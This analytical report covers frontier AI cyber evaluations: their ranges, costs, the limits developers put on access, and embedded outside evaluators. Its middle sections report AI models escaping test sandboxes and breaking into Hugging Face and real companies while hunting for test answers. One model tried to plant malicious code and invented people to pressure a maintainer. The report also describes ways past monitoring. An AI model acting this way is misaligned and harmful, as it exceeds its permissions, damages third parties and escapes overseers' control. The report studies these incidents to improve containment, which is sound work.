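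The score on the Zero Energy range rose from zero with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, to a full pass with GPT-6 Astra, released in September. This is good evidence of a large improvement, but without intermediate results it gives little idea of the size. AISI cannot quantify how much harder the range is than The Last Ones.

In the transcripts, AISI's specialists saw both Astra models form hypotheses, design experiments to test them, and build or repair their own tools. No model had behaved this way on the institute's earlier ranges. A scoring program that checked only for the hash would have recorded the same success whether the model had done original research or followed a familiar method.

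AISI lists other limits besides the disabled safeguards and the lack of a security team. The company's network is small and has no cloud services, real users or neglected old systems. A small network gives an attacker fewer ways in but also less to search. The models didn't have to stay hidden, keep their access or do any damage. AISI also did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

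The institute wants readers to treat the findings as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. This is reasonable for the network the models faced, because a better scaffold, a bigger budget or a human assistant might have improved their results. It is less certain for the network AISI meant to build, because the router error made the test easier and the models might succeed less often once AISI corrects it. The next version will test separately whether a model can get in from outside and what it can do from a foothold inside, Mathur reports.

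Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* describes the Astra models as far more capable than Claude Mythos Preview at finding attack paths. That may be true, but AISI has published Zero Energy results only for OpenAI's models, so the range cannot yet support a direct comparison. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, said the results did not prove that AI could reliably break into any hardened organisation or evade a capable security team. But he thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could break into some British company networks on their own. He noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

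### Testing on real phones and software

Irregular's FrontierCyber suite uses real devices and current software, which makes it less artificial than a simulated company but means it needs a laboratory. The firm maintains racks of devices, systems for resetting each target to the same condition, controlled network connections, and instruments that record what the model reaches.

When Irregular estimates a challenge's difficulty in advance, it considers factors such as the programming language, how closely security researchers have studied the software, how many steps an attack would probably need and how strong the defences are. It then rates the challenge Easy, Medium, Hard or Elite.

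The instruments can also detect partial success. In one setup, Irregular installs an app with a unique name on a phone. A web browser has no legitimate way to learn which other apps are on the phone, so if the name appears in the model's reasoning during a browser challenge, the model has very probably got past a protection. On a pass-or-fail test, the same attempt would count as a failure if the model never reached the final goal.

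Irregular reports the following success rates for two OpenAI models.

| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

The order of the difficulty bands looks unreliable. GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on Hard challenges than on Easy ones, and GPT-6 Astra did better on Hard than on Medium. Either the predictions are rough or the bands contain too few challenges to give stable percentages. The finding that GPT-6 Astra is stronger doesn't depend on the order, because it did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three lower bands. Unlike Zero Energy's success rate, the suite also still has room to measure better models.

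Testing models on real targets has running costs that an unchanging test avoids. Results from different dates aren't comparable, so a tester who wants to compare a new model with older ones has to pay to run the older ones again. Irregular also tells makers about the flaws that models find in their products, so a challenge that one model solved may be harder for the next.

### The price of an unpublished flaw

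The evaluation company EquiStamp was asked for a "hard mode" version of a popular cyber benchmark, in which models would have to find and exploit serious unpublished vulnerabilities. Chris Canal, its chief executive, told Axios that doing this responsibly would mean buying information about zero-days on the exploit market. Each can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal said he would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

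A tester who buys a zero-day knows that the flaw exists and can be exploited, so a model that finds nothing has missed something. An open search of real software lacks this advantage, since a FrontierCyber challenge that no model has solved may have no practical way in.

However, the purchase does not stay useful for long. If the tester reports the flaw, the software's maker can repair it and publish the details, which leaves the test with the same weakness as any other test of known flaws. Keeping the flaw secret preserves the test but leaves everyone who uses the software exposed. With a closed model, the text of each attempt also passes through the developer's servers, so the tester must trust the developer to keep the flaw secret and not train on it.

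One AI company dismissed Canal's concern and told him that its model could use the open internet as an "exploit finder". That would save the purchase price, but the model would be probing systems without their owners' consent. AISI's *Incident Report* describes how, in July 2026, the institute ran one hacking challenge 122 times with several models that had access to the open internet. In 10 of the runs, a model took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

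AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its systems and contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Zero Energy later ran without internet access. A serious test therefore needs isolation and live monitoring, with dedicated staff for both. On 1 October, AISI published an update on its security changes and the work that remained.

### A worked budget

Comparing three models on ten simulated networks, with ten attempts by each model on each network, takes 300 runs. The table shows their cost at the Zero Energy medians and, for comparison, at the price of a 100-million-token range run with older or open-weight models, a figure from The Decoder's *open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. It also shows the cost of twenty zero-days at Canal's figures.

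| Item | Cost of one | Number | Total | Cost of one reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run at GPT-6.2 Astra's median | $168 | 300 | $50,400 | Help Net Security |
| Run at GPT-6 Astra's median | $429 | 300 | $128,700 | Help Net Security |
| Run with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 | About $85 | 300 | About $25,500 | The Decoder |
| Run with GLM-5.2 | About $46 | 300 | About $13,800 | The Decoder |
| Run with DeepSeek V4-Pro | $1.19 | 300 | About $360 | The Decoder |
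| Purchased zero-day | $50,000 to $100,000 | 20 | $1 million to $2 million | Axios |

On these figures, the zero-days cost roughly 8 to 40 times as much as the computing for the Astra runs. The computing totals are only a guide, because medians don't reflect the occasional very long run and the Astra medians come from runs that succeeded. A model that keeps failing can keep using tokens until it reaches its limit, so a weak model may cost more to test than a strong one.

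The budget above covers only one set-up, which may help explain why testers told Axios in July that computing was making cyber benchmarks too expensive to build. Axios gives no amounts, but if the tester tries three scaffolds at two token budgets, the 300 runs become 1,800, at a cost of about $302,000 to $772,000. Repeating that for four rounds of new models in a year brings the total to between $1.2 million and $3.1 million. Practice runs to find good prompts, and repeats of runs that failed for technical reasons, would add to it.

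Larger token budgets also bring diminishing returns. Each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points to the success rate, so five such gains require 32 times as many tokens.

The newest models, which most need testing, can also cost more per token. GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2.30 per million tokens (its median cost divided by its median use of 73.1 million tokens), compared with about $0.85 for the Claude Opus models in the table.

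A tester with enough money may still not have enough time or equipment. At GPT-6.2 Astra's median, 300 runs take 4,620 hours, which is more than six months if done one after another. To finish in four weeks, a tester would need about seven copies of the range running day and night, or 19 at GPT-6 Astra's slower pace. To finish in the four days UK AISI had with GPT-6.2 Astra, it would need 48 copies at that model's pace. Each copy takes up server space, and the developer's rate limit has to be high enough for all of them.

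The complaint is believable for a small organisation that wants to run a large suite on every new model. It is much less convincing for a dozen runs on a single range, which would cost about $2,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost per run.

### What it costs to build the tests

Preparing a test can cost far more than running it. British procurement records list some prices, though not for Zero Energy. A 2024 contract for private capture-the-flag exercises that would run for four months was worth £440,000, according to the government's register of public contracts (Contracts Finder, 2024). The department that houses UK AISI then paid the research non-profit Rethink Priorities £545,000 for another set (Contracts Finder, 2025).

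Simulated networks cost somewhat more. Contracts Finder (2025) lists a £590,500 contract for range scenarios based on critical national infrastructure, such as power or water systems. The supplier was Hack The Box, a cyber-training company, which had to design both the networks and the tasks an AI agent would attempt in them, according to Stotles' *Cyber Evaluations*. Contracts Finder (2025) also lists a £999,600 contract for scenarios based on ordinary company networks.

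The four contracts total almost £2.6 million, more than 20 times the higher computing bill for the 300 Astra runs. They covered several sets of tests that the buyers could use on many models, so the cost per model falls with each new model tested, until the tests saturate.

Staff costs are harder to isolate. UK AISI also engaged Rethink Priorities UK as a research and evaluation partner under a contract worth £5 million, according to Stotles' *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities*. That contract covers both cyber tests and research into how well models act on their own, so only part of it belongs in a cyber budget. None of these contracts includes the salaries of the institute's own specialists, or the time NCSC experts spent reviewing Zero Energy, which they could have spent defending real networks.

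## Why do developers limit access, and how can it be made safer?

A tester with skilled staff, simulated networks and money still needs the developer's consent, and developers have serious reasons to hesitate. Giving an outsider access could make the model easier to steal, expose trade secrets or let someone misuse a version without safeguards. Supporting the tester also takes staff time. The tests themselves can also cause harm. In summer 2026, two developers and a government institute disclosed that models had attacked real organisations during cyber tests.

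### What a developer could lose

Someone who stole a model's weights could train the model to stop refusing harmful requests and then share it, and the company could never recover every copy. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar case at Meta, which gave approved outside researchers its LLaMA model in February 2023. The full weights ended up on BitTorrent, a public file-sharing network.

Better hacking ability makes a model more attractive to thieves. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company concluded in early April that Mythos was capable enough to draw well-resourced attackers. The company moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. It also cut the number of people and programs with standing access to systems that hold weights or customer data. Letting testers work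 directly with the weights would work against that cut by adding accounts with access.

A competitor that learns how a company built its model may not need the weights. In 2025, US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with economic espionage over information about the data centres where Google trains its AI. An in-depth outside test could expose similar secrets, such as training methods or the company's own test results. Even a model's ordinary replies can help a competitor. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek might have used mass automated queries to collect replies from OpenAI's models and trained its own models on them, a practice called distillation.

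A criminal who stole a cyber tester's login would get access to a model without safeguards, which the company would not sell to the public. Attackers have already used credentials stolen from suppliers to reach those suppliers' customers. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen access tokens from a chatbot that many businesses had connected to their Salesforce customer records, and had used the tokens to copy large volumes of data.

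A more ordinary reason to limit access is the staff time it takes. Someone at the company has to vet the tester's people, set up the right version of the model, answer questions, review logs and close the accounts afterwards. Before a release, much of this work probably falls on engineers who are busy preparing the same model.

These are good reasons for precautions, but they don't all apply to every test. A tester who sends text to the company's server never holds the weights, so the LLaMA leak isn't good evidence about the risks of that arrangement. Hurel and colleagues call some of the threats hypothetical, and most of the cases they collect involve employees, criminals, competitors or commercial suppliers rather than evaluators. They add that companies disclose few incidents, so the public record may be incomplete. For cyber testing, the strongest of the four concerns is misuse of a version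 without safeguards, because testers need such a version to do the job properly.

### The RUSI taskforce's risk matrix

Hurel and colleagues wrote their May 2026 report for a taskforce at RUSI, a British defence and security think tank, with support from Google. The taskforce held three online workshops between October and December 2025. Across the workshops and separate consultations, 39 experts contributed, including evaluators, security specialists, government officials and staff of AI developers. Participants and other specialists reviewed drafts in early 2026. The report covers closed models and private or academic testers, but not government bodies such as UK AISI.

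The taskforce sorts the dangers into seven risks, with "weaponisation" as a possible outcome. A matrix rates how much each type of access contributes to each risk. "High" means an attack would be much harder without that access, "medium" that the access helps noticeably, and "low" that it helps only indirectly. The report's summary counts six types of access, but the matrix has eight rows, partly because it separates training data from evaluation results. The ratings are expert judgments rather than measured frequencies, and the report describes them as indicative.

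The table below gives the matrix's ratings for the most basic type of access, which is sending requests to a model and reading its output. The last two columns come from the taskforce's separate list of controls.

| Risk | What happens | Rating for basic access | One proposed control | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone obtains a working copy | Medium | Logging and review of test sessions | Both |
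| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough to build a similar model | Low | Review of query patterns | Developer |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model itself | Not applicable | None listed | None listed |
| Safety bypass | Someone gets around the safeguards | High | A time limit on adversarial testing | Both |
| Accidental exposure | Sensitive material leaks by mistake | Low | Secure handling environments | Developer |
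| Credential compromise | Someone steals a tester's login | Medium | Hardware security keys | Developer |
| Access persistence | Access stays open after the test | Medium | Automatic expiry of logins | Developer |
| Weaponisation (outcome) | Someone uses the model to do real harm | Medium | Prompt disclosure of dangerous abilities | Both |

When a private firm tests an unreleased model on a simulated network, with safeguards off, through the developer's servers, the risk of theft is rated medium because the model's output could be used to train a copy, which is known as distillation. A large cyber suite can use billions of tokens, so honest testing may look much like an attempt to copy the model. The taskforce suggests a contract that bans "distillation-style" logging of the model's output, but the firm has to keep transcripts to check whether the model cheated. Rules on how the firm stores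 and deletes transcripts, which the taskforce also proposes, would suit a cyber test better than a broad ban on logging.

The high rating for safety bypass matters little here, because the developer has already removed the safeguards. The medium ratings for credential compromise and weaponisation look too low, since a stolen login would give immediate access to the unprotected model. Accidental exposure should also be rated higher than low in a test on real software, where transcripts may contain working attacks on unpatched flaws. Hurel and colleagues expect users to adjust the ratings to their own circumstances.

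The controls place most of the burden on developers, who are responsible for every technical measure. Developers and evaluators share the contractual measures and nearly all the procedural ones, and no measure falls to evaluators alone. This division gives little sign that Google's support tilted the report in developers' favour. However, the list includes no controls for model manipulation, although the matrix rates that risk high for testers who can change a model's weights.

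A cyber tester also gives the model tools, a place to run code and sometimes a network connection. The matrix has a row for this, in which weaponisation is "not applicable". The report is mainly about people who exploit access and largely leaves out models that misbehave on their own. That omission looked much more serious two months after publication.

### When the test itself does harm

In July 2026, several OpenAI models bypassed the controls meant to keep them off the internet during the company's own cyber tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model. Copies of the model shared what they found, although they were supposed to work separately. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and then into Hugging Face, apparently in search of answers to the test.

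The tests used ExploitGym, which has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another. Many of the models kept trying, and some took increasingly risky approaches.

OpenAI had missed earlier warnings. One of its teams noticed unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not know how significant the May findings were. They repaired the affected service and restarted the tests. An alert exposed the activity on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported the break-in. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' reasoning, but it had not applied them to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

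The incident also supports developers' worries about versions without safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the public ChatGPT product's software and instructions.

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to check its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. Anthropic found three intrusions into real organisations, across six runs. In the most serious, a real company shared its name with the fictional target, and the model reached a database with several hundred rows of the company's live data. The two victims Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

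All three intrusions began in test environments from Irregular, the outside evaluator behind FrontierCyber. Anthropic told the models that they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two firms had left a connection open. Neither firm had checked the connection or the transcripts closely enough to notice.

Anthropic later found a fourth intrusion, from January, while gathering transcripts for METR to review. Anthropic (2026) then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. Because all four intrusions happened in environments from the same partner, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a problem in the supply chain for evaluations rather than four separate failures by models.

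That explains how the models got out, but not why they attacked. Anthropic first called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models wrote that they believed they were in a simulation. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing. Mythos 5 usually continued even when researchers edited the record to make it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

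UK AISI's July incident differed because the institute had deliberately allowed internet access. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, a model tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented people to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no real-world harm from these actions, but acknowledges that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

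Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. These percentages are a poor guide to how the models would behave elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some models reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. Faulty instructions also led some models to believe that the task had no permitted solution. AISI's 10 runs in 122 are not comparable with Anthropic's six in 141,006, because AISI's total includes failed attempts, while Anthropic counted only successful intrusions.

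AISI discovered the behaviour three days after it began. The institute had no system for watching this test as it ran, so the alarm came from its general security monitoring.

Restricting tests to developers would not remove the danger shown by these incidents, because none of the organisations involved had adequate containment. The most extensive break-in happened during a developer's own tests, on its own systems, and the victim reported the attack before the developer had traced it. Anthropic's incidents involved a developer and a private evaluator together, and AISI's involved a government body with more resources than most testers. Excluding outsiders would also remove a check, since Anthropic found its fourth intrusion while preparing records for an outside reviewer. The incidents do justify much stricter conditions for anyone who runs such tests, including developers.

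### How the European Commission responded

OpenAI and Anthropic told the European Commission about their incidents before making them public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). In August, the Commission took its first regulatory step under the AI Act by sending information requests to more than 30 AI companies (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). According to Nemko Digital, it asked how they protect their models from theft and what access they give outside evaluators. A company that protects its models by denying evaluators access may therefore have to explain why.

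The European Commission convened its panel of scientific experts on 9 October to discuss loss of control over models. It also sent Anthropic and OpenAI further questions about security, outside evaluation and monitoring, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies, perhaps that month or in January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

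Lawyers and officials disagree about whether the AI Act covers such incidents. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the Hugging Face break-in probably falls outside the act's reporting rules, because the act exempts testing before a model reaches the market. A Commission official quoted by Punto Informatico agreed that the rules do not apply during testing, but said they do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market. On that reading, an otherwise exempt test could fall under the act if the model escapes.

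### Ways to make access safer

Anthropic paused outside cyber tests of its unreleased models after the July discoveries. By 31 August it had resumed them, but testers who use models with reduced cyber safeguards must now follow practices that Anthropic says it also follows.

By default, the test runs in a sealed environment whose only outside connection is to the model, and the tester keeps the access keys outside it. Before the test, the tester checks that the environment is sealed, has the model try to break out under close supervision, and confirms that each task has a solution. The instructions state which systems and actions are allowed. They should tell the model not to use the internet, for example, instead of assuring it that there is no connection. A monitor follows the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the model goes beyond what the instructions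 allow.

These practices address the kinds of failure that occurred over the summer. Checking the seal would probably have caught the open connection in Irregular's environments, and live monitoring could have stopped AISI's runs sooner. But cyber testers may struggle to meet two of the requirements. A test on a real phone or router may have no solution, which would break the rule that every task must have one. Testers also can't monitor reasoning they can't see, and UK AISI lacked full access to the reasoning of two earlier OpenAI models. A developer that requires this monitoring must therefore grant more access than some testers have had.

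Monitors can fail too. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour in its incidents, but a monitor that reviewed the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 intrusion because it also accepted the model's claim that it was in a simulation. Lawrence Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that tighter sandboxes and monitoring help but do not solve the underlying problem of containing something much smarter than the people who built the container.

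Secure computing facilities do more to prevent theft of a model's weights than to contain the model. One kind is a secure enclave, a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from the rest, where a tester could analyse the weights without copying them. Hurel and colleagues recommend enclaves, as do Tlaie and Farrell. Enclaves would be most useful for white-box tests. They would add little to an ordinary cyber-range test, where the tester only exchanges text with the model, and they would not stop a model from attacking other systems through the tools and connections the tester had given it.

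Testing on the developer's premises would keep the weights and confidential documents in the building. Tlaie and Farrell called this the preferred arrangement in 2025 but considered it unfeasible at the time. It has particular drawbacks for cyber tests. UK AISI runs its ranges on its own physical servers, so it would have to move or rebuild them, or connect them to the company's network. The company might also see the tester's private tasks, which lose their value if a model trains on them. A hacking test inside the company also puts the model closer to the systems that most need protection. In July, OpenAI's models gained full administrator control of one of the company's research clusters. Any range on a developer's premises would need to be strictly separated from the company's other computers.

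Time-limited credentials take comparatively little effort. The developer sets each login to expire when the test ends, so forgotten accounts don't stay open and a thief can use a stolen login only for a limited time. Expiry would not have prevented the summer's incidents, because the testers had valid access throughout and each of Anthropic's runs lasted only 10 to 34 hours. It can also stop researchers from repeating a test months later, unless the developer issues a new login.

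Accreditation would let an outside body decide which testers are secure enough. Tlaie and Farrell want national authorities to certify evaluators, and Hurel and colleagues propose a security assessment before a tester gets access. A certificate that all developers accepted would spare small testers from satisfying each company separately. Companies would also find it harder to use security as an excuse for turning away critical evaluators.

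But certifying the organisation alone would not be enough. Irregular and UK AISI were experienced testers and would probably have qualified before July. Their failures occurred in particular set-ups, where a connection was open by mistake or nobody had reconsidered an old decision to allow internet access. An accreditor would therefore also need to check individual tests, at least when the model is unreleased and its safeguards are off. These checks would use up some of the few days that some testers get before a release, unless developers gave them access earlier.

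## Can an evaluator be independent when the developer sets the terms?

Even an accredited evaluator with a perfectly sealed test environment would need an agreement with the developer on who takes part, which models they can access, how long they have and what they may publish. Each of these terms can change what the public learns about a model, even if nobody falsifies anything. The developer often has a legitimate reason for them, such as security.

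### How the terms can change the findings

The developer starts by choosing the evaluator. *Under the radar?* (2024), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, found that companies decided whether evaluations happened at all and that evaluators without existing ties to them had limited access. Such ties can affect the results even when every evaluator reports honestly. Suppose half the available evaluators would find a certain kind of serious flaw 60% of the time, and the other half 20% of the time. A developer that picks one at random has a 40% chance of hearing about such a flaw. If it invites back only those who reported nothing, the chance falls to 33% in the second round and 28% in the third.

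A narrow scope has a more immediate effect, because nobody tests what lies outside it. An evaluator hired to examine a finished product may correctly report finding nothing alarming while the company runs a more dangerous research model internally.

Short visits limit how much evidence an evaluator can check. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how people could lose control of AI, investigated at OpenAI's offices. They had two days on site at first and six in the end, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

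Confidentiality agreements give the developer a say in the wording of the evaluator's report. In a "note on independence" at the start of its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve the text. Lawyers may need to check a report for trade secrets, but a communications team also protects the company's reputation, so its approval is harder to justify on security grounds.

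In another project at OpenAI, METR and Redwood gave the company a 61-page report but agreed to publish only a broad summary. Soni and Mehraj report in *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators could not independently disclose that it had. Readers of such a summary can't tell whether a topic is missing because the evaluators found nothing or because the company removed it.

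Finally, evaluators want to be invited back. Lawrence Chan's remark to Axios about staying on good terms with the companies reflected this concern, and a reader's comment on the online essay *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad* also mentions evaluators who worried about losing their connection to the models if they spoke out. Chan's remark carries more weight because he had worked for an evaluator, but he gave no example of a report that had changed because of this pressure.

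### Is there evidence of actual bias?

The evidence that evaluators face pressure is much stronger than the evidence that their results are distorted. METR's note and the terms of the OpenAI project document restrictions. None of these accounts identifies a case in which an evaluator softened or dropped a finding to please a developer.

Evaluators have also published some unflattering findings after the developer's review. In its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, METR said that the result depended heavily on how it treated the model's cheating. In their summary of the project at OpenAI, METR and Redwood disclosed an exploit that AI agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they reported that they had not verified the fixes.

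These examples can't show whether evaluators are independent, because a published report would not include a finding that the developer suppressed. Outsiders would need a record of which evaluators a company turned down, what information it refused to supply and which passages it removed. Researchers could test for influence directly by giving two equally skilled teams the same model and letting the developer review only one team's report. They could also compare an evaluator's reports on closed models with its reports on open-weight models, which it can test without the developer's permission. But the models and companies would differ too, so any difference in tone would be hard to interpret.

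Weak methods make bias harder to spot. Redwood's Alex Mallen said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make results informative outside the settings of a test. When honest evaluators can get different results by choosing different settings, it is hard to tell whether a result that favours the developer is biased.

### What developers want outsiders to do

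The Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes three functions that outside assessors can serve: confirmation, robustness and supplementation. In confirmation, the assessor checks the developer's own work. It might rerun tests whose results fell close to a danger threshold, or examine whether a set of capture-the-flag tasks measures real offensive skill or only puzzle-solving. In a robustness assessment, the assessor uses methods it chooses itself. In supplementation, it lends the developer specialists or extra staff during a busy period.

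An outsider has much more freedom in a robustness assessment than in a confirmatory or supplementary one. For example, OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached its "Critical" cyber threshold. A confirmatory assessor would check whether OpenAI's evidence supported that judgment. A robustness assessor could attack a hardened target that OpenAI had never used. A supplementary assessor might build a target to OpenAI's specifications, which is useful but gives the public little independent evidence. Under the Forum's approach, the developer decides which combination of assessments it needs and when.

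OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes a similar purpose for outside assessments, which is to confirm the company's safety claims or add evidence to them. In September 2026, OpenAI set out principles under which assessors should also challenge its assumptions and look for risks it has missed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026).

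In the principles, a safety claim is a specific, testable assertion about a model, including the conditions under which it holds. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is managing a risk adequately, and must state the remaining uncertainties. OpenAI wants outsiders to examine whether the evidence supports the argument and whether its staff followed the conditions they had set, which would let assessors check the company's conduct as well as the model's behavior.

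Punto Informatico's *OpenAI permetterà la valutazione dei modelli a terze parti* lists the four areas OpenAI wants assessed: safety cases, critical safeguards, dangerous capabilities and serious misalignment incidents. The dangerous capabilities include cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, and self-improvement. Access must be proportionate and respect legal, security and intellectual-property limits.

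OpenAI also wants time to fix problems before assessors publish them, and the right to request redactions. A delay makes sense when the finding is an unpatched flaw in a safeguard, but less sense when the finding is that a model hacks better than its developer had claimed, since there may be nothing to patch and defenders would benefit from knowing early.

### The evaluators' conditions

Four days before OpenAI published its principles, the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group, published its own demands in *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). More than 100 people signed the document, including the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works within a developer, with access to its internal systems, documents and staff.

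The letter sets five conditions:

1. Evaluators keep full editorial control. Developers do not own or govern them, have no other significant business with them and offer no payment that depends on the findings.
2. Each developer admits several evaluation organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak directly to the company's board. Redactions are temporary and protect only interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
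4. Evaluators have protection from retaliation, including lawsuits, and funding that would survive an unwelcome finding.
5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged staff, including private conversations with relevant employees, except where customers' or other outsiders' data needs protection.

The fifth condition goes furthest beyond OpenAI's principles. By default, the forum would give assessors the same access as a senior employee doing the same work, with some exceptions, whereas OpenAI grants the access it considers proportionate to an agreed question. This difference matters when an assessor finds something unexpected, because under OpenAI's approach they may have to negotiate again before following it up.

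The letter cites an earlier standard, AEF-1, as an example of how to write such conditions into agreed terms, and names METR, Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio as early adopters. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that evaluates AI models, and its head of governance chairs the forum.

Evaluators would benefit from these demands, which would bring them more access and steadier funding. But the first condition could cost them money, because it rules out other significant business with the developers they assess. People from Transluce and METR signed in a personal capacity, and two months later both organisations agreed to work at OpenAI with less access than the letter had called for. Apparently, even well-regarded evaluators lacked the bargaining power to get those terms from OpenAI.

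### From the first pilot to the September pledges

METR ran the first embedded assessment at a frontier developer in March 2026, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the research organisation GovAI. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. A change to a single software setting caused the system to misclassify agents' activity, which made it much less likely that anyone would review that activity. METR considered the flaw very hard to notice without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. The finding is good evidence for embedding, because an outsider who only exchanged text with a model could hardly have found the flaw.

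The project at OpenAI that produced the 61-page report ran from 21 July to 11 August. METR and Redwood each sent one researcher. The two researchers had OpenAI staff with them on site and used company devices that never left the building. Besides the flaw in the monitoring, they found a possible way for OpenAI's Codex coding agents to escape their restrictions and act with all of a user's permissions.

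The Hugging Face investigation took place over the same summer. Charnock and colleagues note that the investigators could not query the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. The investigators did obtain a fuller set of transcripts after asking about gaps in the first set, which would probably have been harder at a distance.

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company was "unilaterally committing" to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman of OpenAI followed on 12 September, promising "employee-like access". Later that month, executives of six companies, including Google, Meta and Nvidia, signed a voluntary White House accord, NPR reports. They pledged to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, a much less specific commitment than Altman's.

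Anthropic then named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group, according to the Tom's Guide article *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The joint group appears to break the forum's first condition, which bars other significant business between the two sides. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in AI safety over five years.

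METR had a different role at Anthropic in October, investigating the incidents in which Claude models had broken into real organisations during cyber tests. Such an investigation lets METR examine real transcripts and decisions, but doesn't give it the continuing view of new models that Amodei's pledge implied. At the time, Anthropic was also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own funding.

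The same month, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed the two men's account and said it remained committed to embedded assessors. Whatever the reason for the dismissals, employees who connect them with outside evaluators may say less when an assessor interviews them, and the assessor would have trouble detecting what they held back.

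### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the assessors get some of the resources OpenAI's researchers use, such as checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on what each evaluation needs.

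*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, shows that the terms developers set vary a good deal. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that assessors can publish after OpenAI has redacted confidential information.

| Assessor | Subject | Duration | Staff interviews | Publication and redaction | Reported by |
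|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether it would notice | Four months, with a team of six | Staff selected by OpenAI | Two reports. OpenAI may request redactions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | thezvi, Mother Jones |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks, with about eight more intended in early 2027 | Researchers approved by OpenAI | No public results about internal-only models | thezvi, Mother Jones |
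| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run | None reported | None reported | Publication after OpenAI redacts confidential information | thezvi, Boise State Public Radio |
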